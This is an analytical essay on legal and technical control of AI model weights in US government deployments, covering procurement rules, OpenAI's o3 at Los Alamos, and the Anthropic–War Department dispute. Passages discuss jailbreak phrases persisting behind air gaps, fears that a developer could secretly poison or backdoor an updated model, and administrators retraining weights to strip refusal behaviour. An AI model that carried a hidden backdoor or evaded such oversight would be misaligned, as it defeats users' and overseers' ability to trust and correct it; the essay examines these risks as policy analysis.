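If a machine's hardware doesn't hide the model's weights, only rules and promises stop the owner's administrators from copying them. At Los Alamos, the most important of these is presumably OpenAI's agreement with the laboratory, which neither side has published. Federal law still gives a good idea of what such an agreement can contain, because it sets the government's default rights in software that a company developed with its own money.

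### Commercial licences

Agencies buy most software on the seller's usual terms. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.212 Computer software* requires them to accept the licence the vendor customarily gives the public, if it is consistent with federal law and meets their needs. An agency generally can't require the vendor to give up the right to modify, reproduce or disclose the software. Under *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*, in the Defense Department's supplement to the regulation (DFARS), the government has only the rights in the licence it bought. If it needs others, it has to negotiate for them and list them in the contract.

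These rules favour the developer of a closed model. Its ordinary customers don't get the weights, so an agency that wants a copy needs an extra right, which the developer can refuse or charge for. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), by the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, adds that many agencies get AI as an upgrade to software they already license, usually under the terms of the existing licence.

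A government-only model can probably count as commercial too. DFARS's *252.227-7014 Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025) treats software as commercial if it was developed or regularly used for non-governmental purposes and the vendor has offered it to the public. Software that needs only a "minor modification" to suit the government also qualifies, and a change is minor if it is of a type that vendors customarily provide commercially. Developers already sell fine-tuning to businesses, so a model fine-tuned to read intelligence reports might qualify, though one trained from the start for weapons design probably wouldn't.

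The government has reasons to want more than the usual licence. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) cites a 2006 Government Accountability Office report that found the Army and Air Force lacked the technical data rights they needed for some weapon systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. This limited how the services could maintain those systems. In August 2025 the Defense Department published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems. The department wants to be able to modify and upgrade these systems, with or without the original contractor, depending on what it can negotiate. Upgrading a closed model without the contractor would mean retraining its weights, which the department can't do unless it has them.

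The General Services Administration has proposed stronger terms for civilian purchases. Its draft clause would require an irrevocable licence for any lawful use, according to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn on PubKGroup. This would matter most to a developer that had delivered its weights, because the developer could no longer end the licence and demand that the weights be deleted. The draft would also give the government ownership of "custom development", which might include a fine-tuned model. IPWatchdog's opinion piece *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) calls the draft commercially unworkable and warns that innovative AI companies could abandon the agency's contracts to protect their intellectual property.

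### Who paid for the model

If a model doesn't count as commercial, the Defense Department's rights depend mostly on who paid for its development. For software developed entirely at private expense, the department gets "restricted rights", which means it can't freely duplicate, reverse engineer or disclose the software, as Contract Management's *Protecting Your Proprietary Rights* (2009) explains. But the standard clause does allow backup copies and modifications for the government's own use, so the department could arguably fine-tune the weights without the developer's permission. The clause also limits a program to one computer at a time, which is hard to apply to a model that runs on many chips at once.

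If the government paid for all the work, it can generally give the results to anyone, including the contractor's competitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Tech Firms Can Protect IP Rights on Federal Agency Contracts*. If the government and the contractor both paid, the department usually gets "government purpose rights", which let it give the software to other companies for government work.

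Fine-tuning makes this difficult. Suppose a developer spends $500 million training a model, and the department pays $5 million to fine-tune it. The department has paid about 1% of the cost:

$5 million ÷ $505 million ≈ 0.01, or 1%

The rules favour dividing software into the smallest practical parts and asking who paid for each. That works if the developer stores the fine-tuning as an adapter, a small separate file of changes to the original weights, but not if the fine-tuning has slightly altered every weight. The department could then claim government purpose rights in the whole model, and the developer could reply that nearly all of its value came from private money. No court appears to have decided such a case, so a careful developer would settle the point in the contract.

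Weights may not count as software. The defence rules define software mainly as programs and code and exclude databases, while a weights file is a collection of numbers that other software reads. Law360's *How Govt AI Protections May Affect Contractors Data Rights* warns that datasets don't count as software, so a civilian agency may keep its minimum default rights in them even when it accepts a commercial licence. A government lawyer might try the same argument with weights.

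### Agreements with a national laboratory

DFARS doesn't govern Los Alamos, because the laboratory belongs to the Energy Department. The ordinary federal purchasing rules also don't apply directly to Triad, the operating contractor, which buys most things in its own name through a department-approved purchasing system. The simplest arrangement would therefore be a licence between OpenAI and Triad, which would bind Triad as it would any other company.

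The Energy Department's standard data clause gives the government ownership of software "first produced" under a laboratory contract such as Triad's, but preserves restrictions on private software that the contractor brings in. OpenAI would therefore keep its rights in the original o3. If Triad's staff retrained the model, the new weights would be partly OpenAI's work and partly the laboratory's, and the clause doesn't clearly settle who would own them. The department can also replace the contractor, as it did at Los Alamos in 2018, and it normally requires that existing purchases can be transferred to the successor. Unless OpenAI's licence prevents this, its weights could pass to a company it hadn't chosen.

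A laboratory can also sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress created for joint research. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. At a contractor-run laboratory, the contractor signs the agreement with the department's approval, so it is directly bound. The partner keeps the technology it brought, and the government receives a licence to use inventions made during the project. The department's standard text forbids the laboratory to disclose the partner's marked proprietary information, and the law allows the parties to keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years.

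A CRADA would suit a study like the 2024 test of GPT-4o on laboratory work. It is less suited to supplying a chatbot to thousands of scientists, because the law distinguishes a CRADA from a purchase. The standard CRADA text also excludes liability for consequential damages, the indirect losses that follow from a breach, which might well include a developer's lost sales after a leak.

A memorandum of understanding, such as the one OpenAI signed with the Energy Department in December 2025, usually states what the parties intend and transfers no rights in software. Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive* reported that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 on safety research, testing and evaluation. A developer can cooperate in this way while still hosting the model, so a memorandum is not evidence that the government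 has received the weights.

### The 2025 prototype agreements

The Pentagon's largest known deals with AI developers were "other transactions", which are agreements for research, prototypes and some production that fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The two sides negotiate the government's rights in the software, and no regulation supplies terms that the agreement leaves out.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* quotes the office's head calling the products "commercially available solutions" (Albon, 2025). But the department didn't have to accept the usual commercial licences, because it was negotiating other transaction agreements.

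A ceiling limits spending but does not commit the department to spend. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists the potential value of OpenAI's agreement as $1,999,999, about 1% of the ceiling, and shows an extension to June 2027. The corresponding entry for Google, HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, lists a value of $1,999,998. The department may have planned to add most of the money through later amendments.

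The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* provided more detail in September 2026, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and much of their promised work was advisory. All four were to brief the department on how their models performed, forecast risks from future models and take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis. In return, the department could give them test datasets and briefings on its missions and plans. Google was also to brief the department on how US adversaries use AI, in both unclassified and classified settings.

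OpenAI's amended agreement of 27 February 2026 covers classified networks. It provides for company engineers to work within the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

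The Intercept reports no contract term on who owns a fine-tuned model or on copying, returning or destroying weights. The redacted passages could contain such a term, since the government withheld the descriptions of later deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The agreements might also not need one if a cloud provider keeps the weights and the department never receives a copy. Neither the Pentagon nor the four developers appear to have published such a term for any deployment.

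Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that when a model reaches the military inside another company's product, a commercial agreement separate from any prototype agreement may set the developer's rights. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's software, so some of Anthropic's protection presumably depends on its contract with Palantir, to which the government may not be a party.

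The table compares the four forms. The last column assumes that a laboratory run by a contractor hosts the model.

| Legal form | Government's rights in privately developed weights | What binds the operating contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial licence | Those in the licence, and any others it negotiates | The licence, if the contractor signs it |
| Cooperative research agreement | None automatically in existing weights; a licence to inventions from the project | The agreement, which the contractor signs |
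| Memorandum of understanding | Usually none | Usually nothing enforceable until a further agreement |
| Prototype other transaction | Whatever the parties negotiate | A separate agreement, unless the contractor is a party |

### Training on classified data

Ownership is hardest to settle when a model's weights have been trained on classified data. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on such data. Models on classified networks could already process classified data but were not trained on it. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data centre would combine a copy of the model with the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with clearances. The department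 planned to test the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

The department would still own the data, but The Decoder doesn't mention who would own the resulting weights. Copyright may not settle this, because American law protects work by human authors and numbers set by a training program probably don't qualify. The practical issue is who may copy and use the weights, which would contain secrets belonging to both the department and the developer. The department couldn't give them to a rival developer unless the agreement allowed it, and the original developer couldn't move them to an ordinary office or use them in a commercial product.

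The second restriction is hard to avoid because models can memorise training data, and researchers have repeatedly got them to reproduce passages of it. A security officer can't check a terabyte of model weights for secrets by reading them, so the department would probably classify the whole file at the level of the most sensitive data used in training.

A developer with a facility clearance might still be able to hold the modified weights. Anthropic, for example, has clearance up to top secret. But a clearance doesn't by itself entitle a company to any particular secret. The developer would also need a government contract that required it to have the weights, and it could keep them only in approved storage. Data on nuclear weapons design would need the Energy Department's permission as well.

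Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. The inventor still owns the invention but can't publish it, and may claim compensation. Similarly, a developer whose model had learned state secrets would probably need the government's permission to use the model, even though the developer still owned it.

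The simplest remedy is for the department to delete the modified model. The developer loses little because it still has the original, but the department loses more because its staff have to repeat the training on another model. Once it has trained the model, the department therefore has a strong reason to resist giving the developer a right to demand deletion. An adapter would reduce the conflict only partly, because the department could keep it after deleting the original weights, but it is of almost no use without the model it was made for.

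### Models whose weights the government keeps

Open models avoid most of this dispute because the developer has no secret weights to protect. In June 2026 Palantir introduced a system for US agencies based on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can train the models on their own data, run them on isolated machines and keep ownership of the result, including the weights. NVIDIA can afford to offer the models on these terms partly because it earns most of its money from chips, and the customers run the models on its hardware. Agencies that own the weights still depend on Palantir for the proprietary software around the model.

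The three nuclear weapons laboratories have gone further and shared weights among themselves. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained without pooling their data. They used federated learning, in which each laboratory trains the same model on its own data and the laboratories then average the weights. Suppose that one weight starts at 0.50 and comes out of a round of training as 0.52, 0.47 and 0.54. The new value for all three laboratories is:

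(0.52 + 0.47 + 0.54) ÷ 3 = 0.51

The software does this for every weight, sends the new set to each laboratory and starts another round. Executives from the three laboratories made the exchange possible with a memorandum of understanding covering data management and the transfer of weights. A memorandum was probably enough because one agency, NNSA, funds the work and oversees all three laboratories, and no outside developer had commercial secrets to protect.

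Doing this with a closed model would be much harder, because every laboratory needs a full copy that its software can read and change. The developer's licence would have to allow all of this and specify who owns the average. The laboratories also haven't solved the problem of memorisation, and they plan more research to ensure that the model learns from the shared data without being able to repeat it.

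The laboratories have a strong reason to continue training models on their own data. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said commercial language models often fall short on questions relevant to NNSA's work because their developers have no access to the specialised data. He said open models have the same limitation, so the laboratories need to do this training whichever kind they choose.

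### If the weights leak

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights fit this description, and a developer can share them with a customer in confidence without losing protection. If the weights become public, the developer may win damages but can't make them secret again.

The threat of prison is probably more useful because it can deter leaks. Under the Economic Espionage Act, theft of a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose a company's secrets without authority face dismissal and up to a year in prison. Most staff at Los Alamos work for Triad rather than the federal government, so the Trade Secrets Act probably doesn't cover them, but the Economic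 Espionage Act does.

The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records, but it exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified records. These exemptions protect a developer only if officials apply them correctly. The Pentagon said it had released the wrong version of an OpenAI contract document to The Intercept. A terabyte of weights on an isolated machine is very unlikely to be released by mistake in this way, but a technical document about the model might be.

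Suing the government is harder than suing a private customer because the government is liable only where Congress has allowed claims. A developer with an ordinary federal contract can bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. Trope explains that the developer must normally keep working while the dispute is pending. Stopping could count as a breach and damage its record when it bids for other contracts. Tillipman notes that the remedy is usually money, paid months or years later. Agreements known as "other transactions" fall outside the act, so their remedies depend largely on what the parties negotiated.

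A vendor may not get its model back by ending the agreement. In March 2026, Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

A developer without a useful contract claim could try suing over wrongful acts by federal employees. In 2005 a federal appeals court let a drug maker pursue such a claim against the Food and Drug Administration, which had posted the company's manufacturing secrets on its website. But a leak from a classified laboratory would be harder to prove, because the government can keep state secrets out of court.

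Secrecy can prevent a court from resolving a dispute, as happened with the A-12, a stealth aircraft that the Pentagon cancelled in 1991. The manufacturers argued that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges couldn't decide that argument without exposing state secrets, and it left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. A developer might similarly know that its model's weights had leaked but be unable to use the records showing who had copied them in court.

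A developer that wins a claim against an agency might still not recover its full loss. The Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, so an agency can't normally promise unlimited compensation. Another law allows exceptions for national defence, but no developer is publicly known to have obtained one. If a model cost $200 million to train and the contract capped damages at $2 million, the developer would recover at most 1% of its training costs.

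A claim against Triad would avoid some of these obstacles because Triad is a private company, though it might still argue that it had only followed the government's instructions. The Energy Department generally reimburses its laboratory contractors for claims by outsiders, as far as its funds allow, unless the contractors' managers acted in bad faith. If OpenAI won, much of the money would therefore probably come from the government.

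## Permitted uses and the developer's control after delivery

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its usage policy without going to court. If a customer asks for help with a cyberattack, the developer can see the requests and close the account the same day. When the model runs on an isolated network, the developer can limit its use only through the contract and the behaviour it trained into the model, and must depend on other people to apply any other controls.

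### What an air gap takes away

Suppose a user discovers a phrase that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a classifier may flag the conversation. Without needing the customer's agreement, the developer's staff can then read the conversation, suspend the user, change the classifier to catch the phrase and, if the fault is in the weights, switch every customer back to an earlier model.

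The phrase could keep working for months behind an air gap. A classifier may still run there, but its alerts stay inside the network, as they do with Claude Gov, whose risk scores Anthropic can't see. Someone at the site would have to notice the problem and tell the developer, which could be difficult if the conversation that revealed it was secret. The site would then have to bring in the fix and test it, and could decide not to install it.

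Replacing the model probably takes the longest. Anthropic stated under oath, in its lawsuit against the War Department, that it can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. This testing helps protect the customer from bad updates, but it also delays improvements.

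The developer's employees with clearances can do much of the work on site if the customer gives them the necessary permissions. The table shows who would probably decide in each case, based on who runs the machines. A contract could change most of the entries.

| Task | Developer's own servers | Isolated site with the developer's cleared staff | Isolated site run by the customer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
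| Watch for misuse | Developer | Cleared staff, if they may see prompts or alerts | Customer |
| Update a classifier | Developer | Cleared staff, once the site admits the new version | Customer, if the developer supplies one |
| Replace a faulty model | Developer | Customer, after its own tests | Customer, after its own tests |
| Suspend a user | Developer | Customer, unless the contract lets the staff do it | Customer |
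| Stop all use | Developer | Customer, unless the contract lets the staff do it | Customer |

A cleared engineer who sees the model helping with an illegal secret operation could report it to a government inspector, but normally couldn't describe it to a manager who lacked the clearance or an official need to know. The developer's executives might then have to decide, without knowing what had happened, whether to end the contract.

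### The two limits Anthropic wanted

In 2026 Anthropic and the War Department fell out over who decides what a delivered model may be used for. The dispute began the previous autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Both limits had applied to the department's use of Claude from the start.

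On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule in his AI strategy, which required an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When the court said Orwellian*, quotes the strategy as also calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude could not yet do this work dependably and that a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For example, data brokers sell location records from mobile phones. An analyst might use them to follow a few people, but a model could go through the records of millions and write a profile of each. If buying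 and analysing the records is legal, a contract for all lawful uses allows this profiling. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

The department replied that the law, not a supplier, sets the limits on what the military may do. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the department, said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. If he was right, the department had a serious practical objection, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to respond. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California,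 found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. *When the court said Orwellian* cites *Foreign Policy* as linking the incident to an operation in Venezuela, where the military used Claude through Palantir. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's performance. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company did nothing to stop it.

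*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the department's position without the personal quarrel. Joel Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that commanders can't be sure what they have if a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

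### Ultimatum and blacklisting

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

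Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the War Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law he relied on could restrict only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts.

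Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts six days later. Around that time, more than 100 business customers asked the company what the designation meant for them. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The department first justified the designation by saying that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. In a 2 March memorandum, Michael wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during operations. He also warned that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. On 17 March he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

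Three days later, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied this in a sworn declaration. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" or to shut off access in military use. He said Anthropic's only role is to supply the model to the department or its main contractor. After delivery, he said, the model doesn't change by itself, and the company can't access it, alter it or read the prompts.

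The government offered no evidence against any of this and changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government was telling Judge Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" an updated model, even if the company had signed the contract the department wanted.

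This fear is harder to dismiss than the first, because a developer could train a model to behave normally except in some rare situation that testers might never try. According to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers argued at a hearing in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and every other developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

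The government's actions also fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and commented, "I think we are very close here". In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Rulings in California

Judge Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations on 26 March while the case went on. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing with it. Her order didn't require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers.

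Lin gave her final decision on 27 August. It concerned section 3252, a 2010 law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a sensitive military system or otherwise subvert it. In her reading, Congress was worried about hidden attacks, and a company that openly insists on a contract term isn't carrying one out. She held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond before imposing them.

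The department's procedure also weakened its case. Its rules call for the official in charge of intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he named none in his letters. The government won on one of Anthropic's broader constitutional claims and on claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

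### The appeals court disagrees

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic did worse in that court, which in April refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

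On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the 2018 law covers not only adversaries but "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic's motive didn't matter under this law, and the judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

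The court also accepted the department's decision to make a clean break with Anthropic rather than review Claude's uses one system at a time. It rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the department had acted over the contract, not Anthropic's public statements. The two courts plainly disagree about retaliation, but their rulings on the definitions need not conflict. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law.

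Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only deception or subversion. She warned that otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. The National Law Review article similarly argues that a supplier of ordinary software that can cut off a customer for not paying, or send updates, might now count as a supply chain risk.

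The department may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department, while the rest of the government can buy it. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

The two courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin stressed that the company can't enforce its usage policy by technical means, while Katsas relied on the restrictions the company trains into the model. Both can be true. Training might make Claude refuse an obvious request to attack people without human approval. But if an officer asks it to rank a list of targets, Claude can't check whether a person or a machine will act on the list.

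### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the government punished Anthropic. It gave its conditions in a statement on 28 February and added contract language on 2 March. OpenAI said it had three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as scoring citizens. It relies on the contract and three other conditions to protect these limits.

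- **Cloud-only deployment.** OpenAI won't put its models on edge devices in the field, because someone might use them there for autonomous killing.
- **Its own safeguards.** OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, and says that running and updating the classifiers lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines.
- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI presents its engineers and safety researchers as additional assurance, and expects the researchers to help improve the system over time.

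OpenAI argued that this was safer than relying mainly on usage policies. It also wanted to calm the conflict between the department and the AI companies. It asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* called OpenAI's conditions "functionally identical" to the ones the department had refused Anthropic. The principles look similar, but the published contract language differs. It allows "all lawful purposes", a phrase Anthropic wouldn't accept without exceptions. It also bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", whereas Anthropic's limit would have applied whether or not the law required it.

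This matters because the department writes its own policy and could change it. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so its models must stay within them even if the government later relaxes them. The published extract cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but nothing in the extract freezes the other rules. A government lawyer could argue that the limit disappears once policy no longer requires human control.

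The change of 2 March strengthened the surveillance terms. They prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, which addresses much of Anthropic's argument about location records. However, they apply only to intentional or deliberate surveillance, so they don't clearly cover a model that collects more than its user intended, which Anthropic had also worried about.

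In a message to his staff on 27 February, which *The Information* published, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department said about it "straight up lies". He wrote this about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the department's business, before OpenAI had published its terms. Engadget quoted the opposite view, that the deal was the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". That could well be true, since Anthropic might have rejected limits that depended on existing law.

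Nobody outside the two organisations can yet check how the safeguards work, since the government redacted the contract's section on system oversight.

### Why Los Alamos is different

OpenAI's statement doesn't mention the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, which doesn't meet the first of these conditions because it is on Venado, a government-owned machine. OpenAI promised the lab advice from cleared researchers, but it has never claimed to run a safety stack on Venado.

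Some of OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile with this history. In February 2026 it wrote that it had not rushed into a contract for classified deployment because its safeguards weren't ready. By then o3 had been running on a classified network at Los Alamos for at least six months. OpenAI presumably meant only contracts with the War Department, while the laboratory belongs to the Energy Department. It also said the new agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, which, taken literally, includes its own arrangement with Los Alamos.

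A supercomputer in New Mexico can't be fitted to a drone, so the reason for avoiding edge devices hardly applies to it. The argument for running and updating classifiers still holds, because a scientist at a weapons laboratory could misuse a model as easily as an officer could. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. It may have accepted less control because the users were a limited group of vetted scientists doing research, and it may also have become stricter as its models improved.

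Cloud hosting gives a developer more control over its model only if the developer can operate something inside the cloud, either through its own cleared staff or through a provider that acts on its instructions. The case of Claude Gov shows that hosting alone is not enough. OpenAI says its agreement with the War Department gives it the right to operate inside the cloud. The department complained that Anthropic had too much control over Claude, but if OpenAI does have this right, it has more practical control over its model than Anthropic had.

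### Do contract limits bind a customer nobody can watch?

The department's behaviour is some evidence that the two limits matter. It was using Claude on its classified systems, and Hegseth praised the model's "exquisite capabilities". If officials had expected to ignore the limits in secret, they would have had little reason to risk losing the model over them. Lin's finding that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic is another possible explanation for the punishment. But Michael had privately tried for months to remove the limits, which suggests he thought they would matter.

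A contract term can work without surveillance because many people have to follow it. Military lawyers can refuse to approve a use it forbids. Contractors such as Palantir have their own agreements with the developer and may see how the customer uses the model. The conversation that annoyed Michael shows that an Anthropic executive knew enough about one operation to ask a question, even though the company couldn't read any prompts.

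All this depends on people who want to comply or are willing to speak up. An agency that meant to break a limit could do so on a network where everyone who knew was bound to secrecy. The agency would also be the first to judge what counts as "lawful" or "mass" surveillance, and the developer might never learn that the question had come up.

Even a developer that discovers a breach has few good options. OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract. This would end its legal duty to supply the model, but the department might need months to replace the model, and the Anthropic case shows how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its demands. A September ruling also lets the government exclude such a company without proving bad intent. A small developer with one large government customer would hesitate to accuse it of a breach.

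### Can technical safeguards replace the contract?

A classifier works best when the forbidden purpose is visible in the text. If a user asks for a plan to track every person who attended a protest in Chicago, the classifier can block the request or alert a cleared employee. It can do so regardless of how the department's lawyers interpret the contract, and without a colleague having to report the request.

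The purpose of a request often isn't clear from the request itself. Suppose an analyst uploads 50,000 phone numbers without names and asks which phones are often in the same place. The numbers may belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans, and a court may or may not have approved the search. The request is the same in each case. A classifier strict enough to stop illegal searches would also block much lawful intelligence work, so the developer would have to ask the analyst for an explanation and trust it.

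OpenAI is confident that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons, because that "would require edge deployment". This is true of a missile that has to recognise its target after losing radio contact, but less convincing for a drone that keeps a link to its base, since a model in a distant data centre could choose the target and other software could pass on the order. Delay and jamming make such a weapon less practical, but not impossible. To prevent this use, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, staff and contract.

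Safeguards that the developer can change also create the risk that worried the department in Anthropic's case. An update to a classifier could block a legitimate request at a critical moment, by mistake or on purpose. Anthropic can't do this to a Claude model already in use, whereas OpenAI says it can update the classifiers around its own models. On the broad reading of the 2018 law, OpenAI's control looks at least as much like an ability to "manipulate" a product as Anthropic's does. The department seems to have accepted the risk because OpenAI agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes, which made a disagreement about what the classifiers should block less likely.

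OpenAI's technical safeguards also depend on contract terms. On a network that the government controls, OpenAI's staff can run their classifiers only as long as the department keeps its promise to give them access. The refusal training in the weights, which went to Los Alamos with o3, is the only technical protection that doesn't need continued access. But if the laboratory's administrators can read and modify the weights, they could train the model to stop refusing, and only an unpublished agreement would forbid it.

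## Why philanthropic research groups cannot easily meet the conditions

Los Alamos had vetted staff, a guarded site and isolated networks long before OpenAI proposed to install o3 there. A philanthropic research group, meaning a nonprofit or academic team that studies AI safety on donated money, would have to acquire all of this for one model. METR is a useful test case because few such groups are better placed. If it can't meet a condition, a university team with a three-year grant probably can't either. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded the organisation in 2022. It measures what frontier models can do without human help and what risks follow. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

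### A clearance needs a sponsor

A group can't buy a facility clearance or apply for one by itself. According to the official guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), it needs a sponsor, either a government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance. The sponsor must show that the group needs classified information to carry out a classified contract. A bidder can get a sponsor before it wins a contract, but only if it needs classified information to prepare the bid (DCSA 2019). The law firm Cooley also warns start-ups on its website, Cooley GO, that they can't apply without a sponsor.

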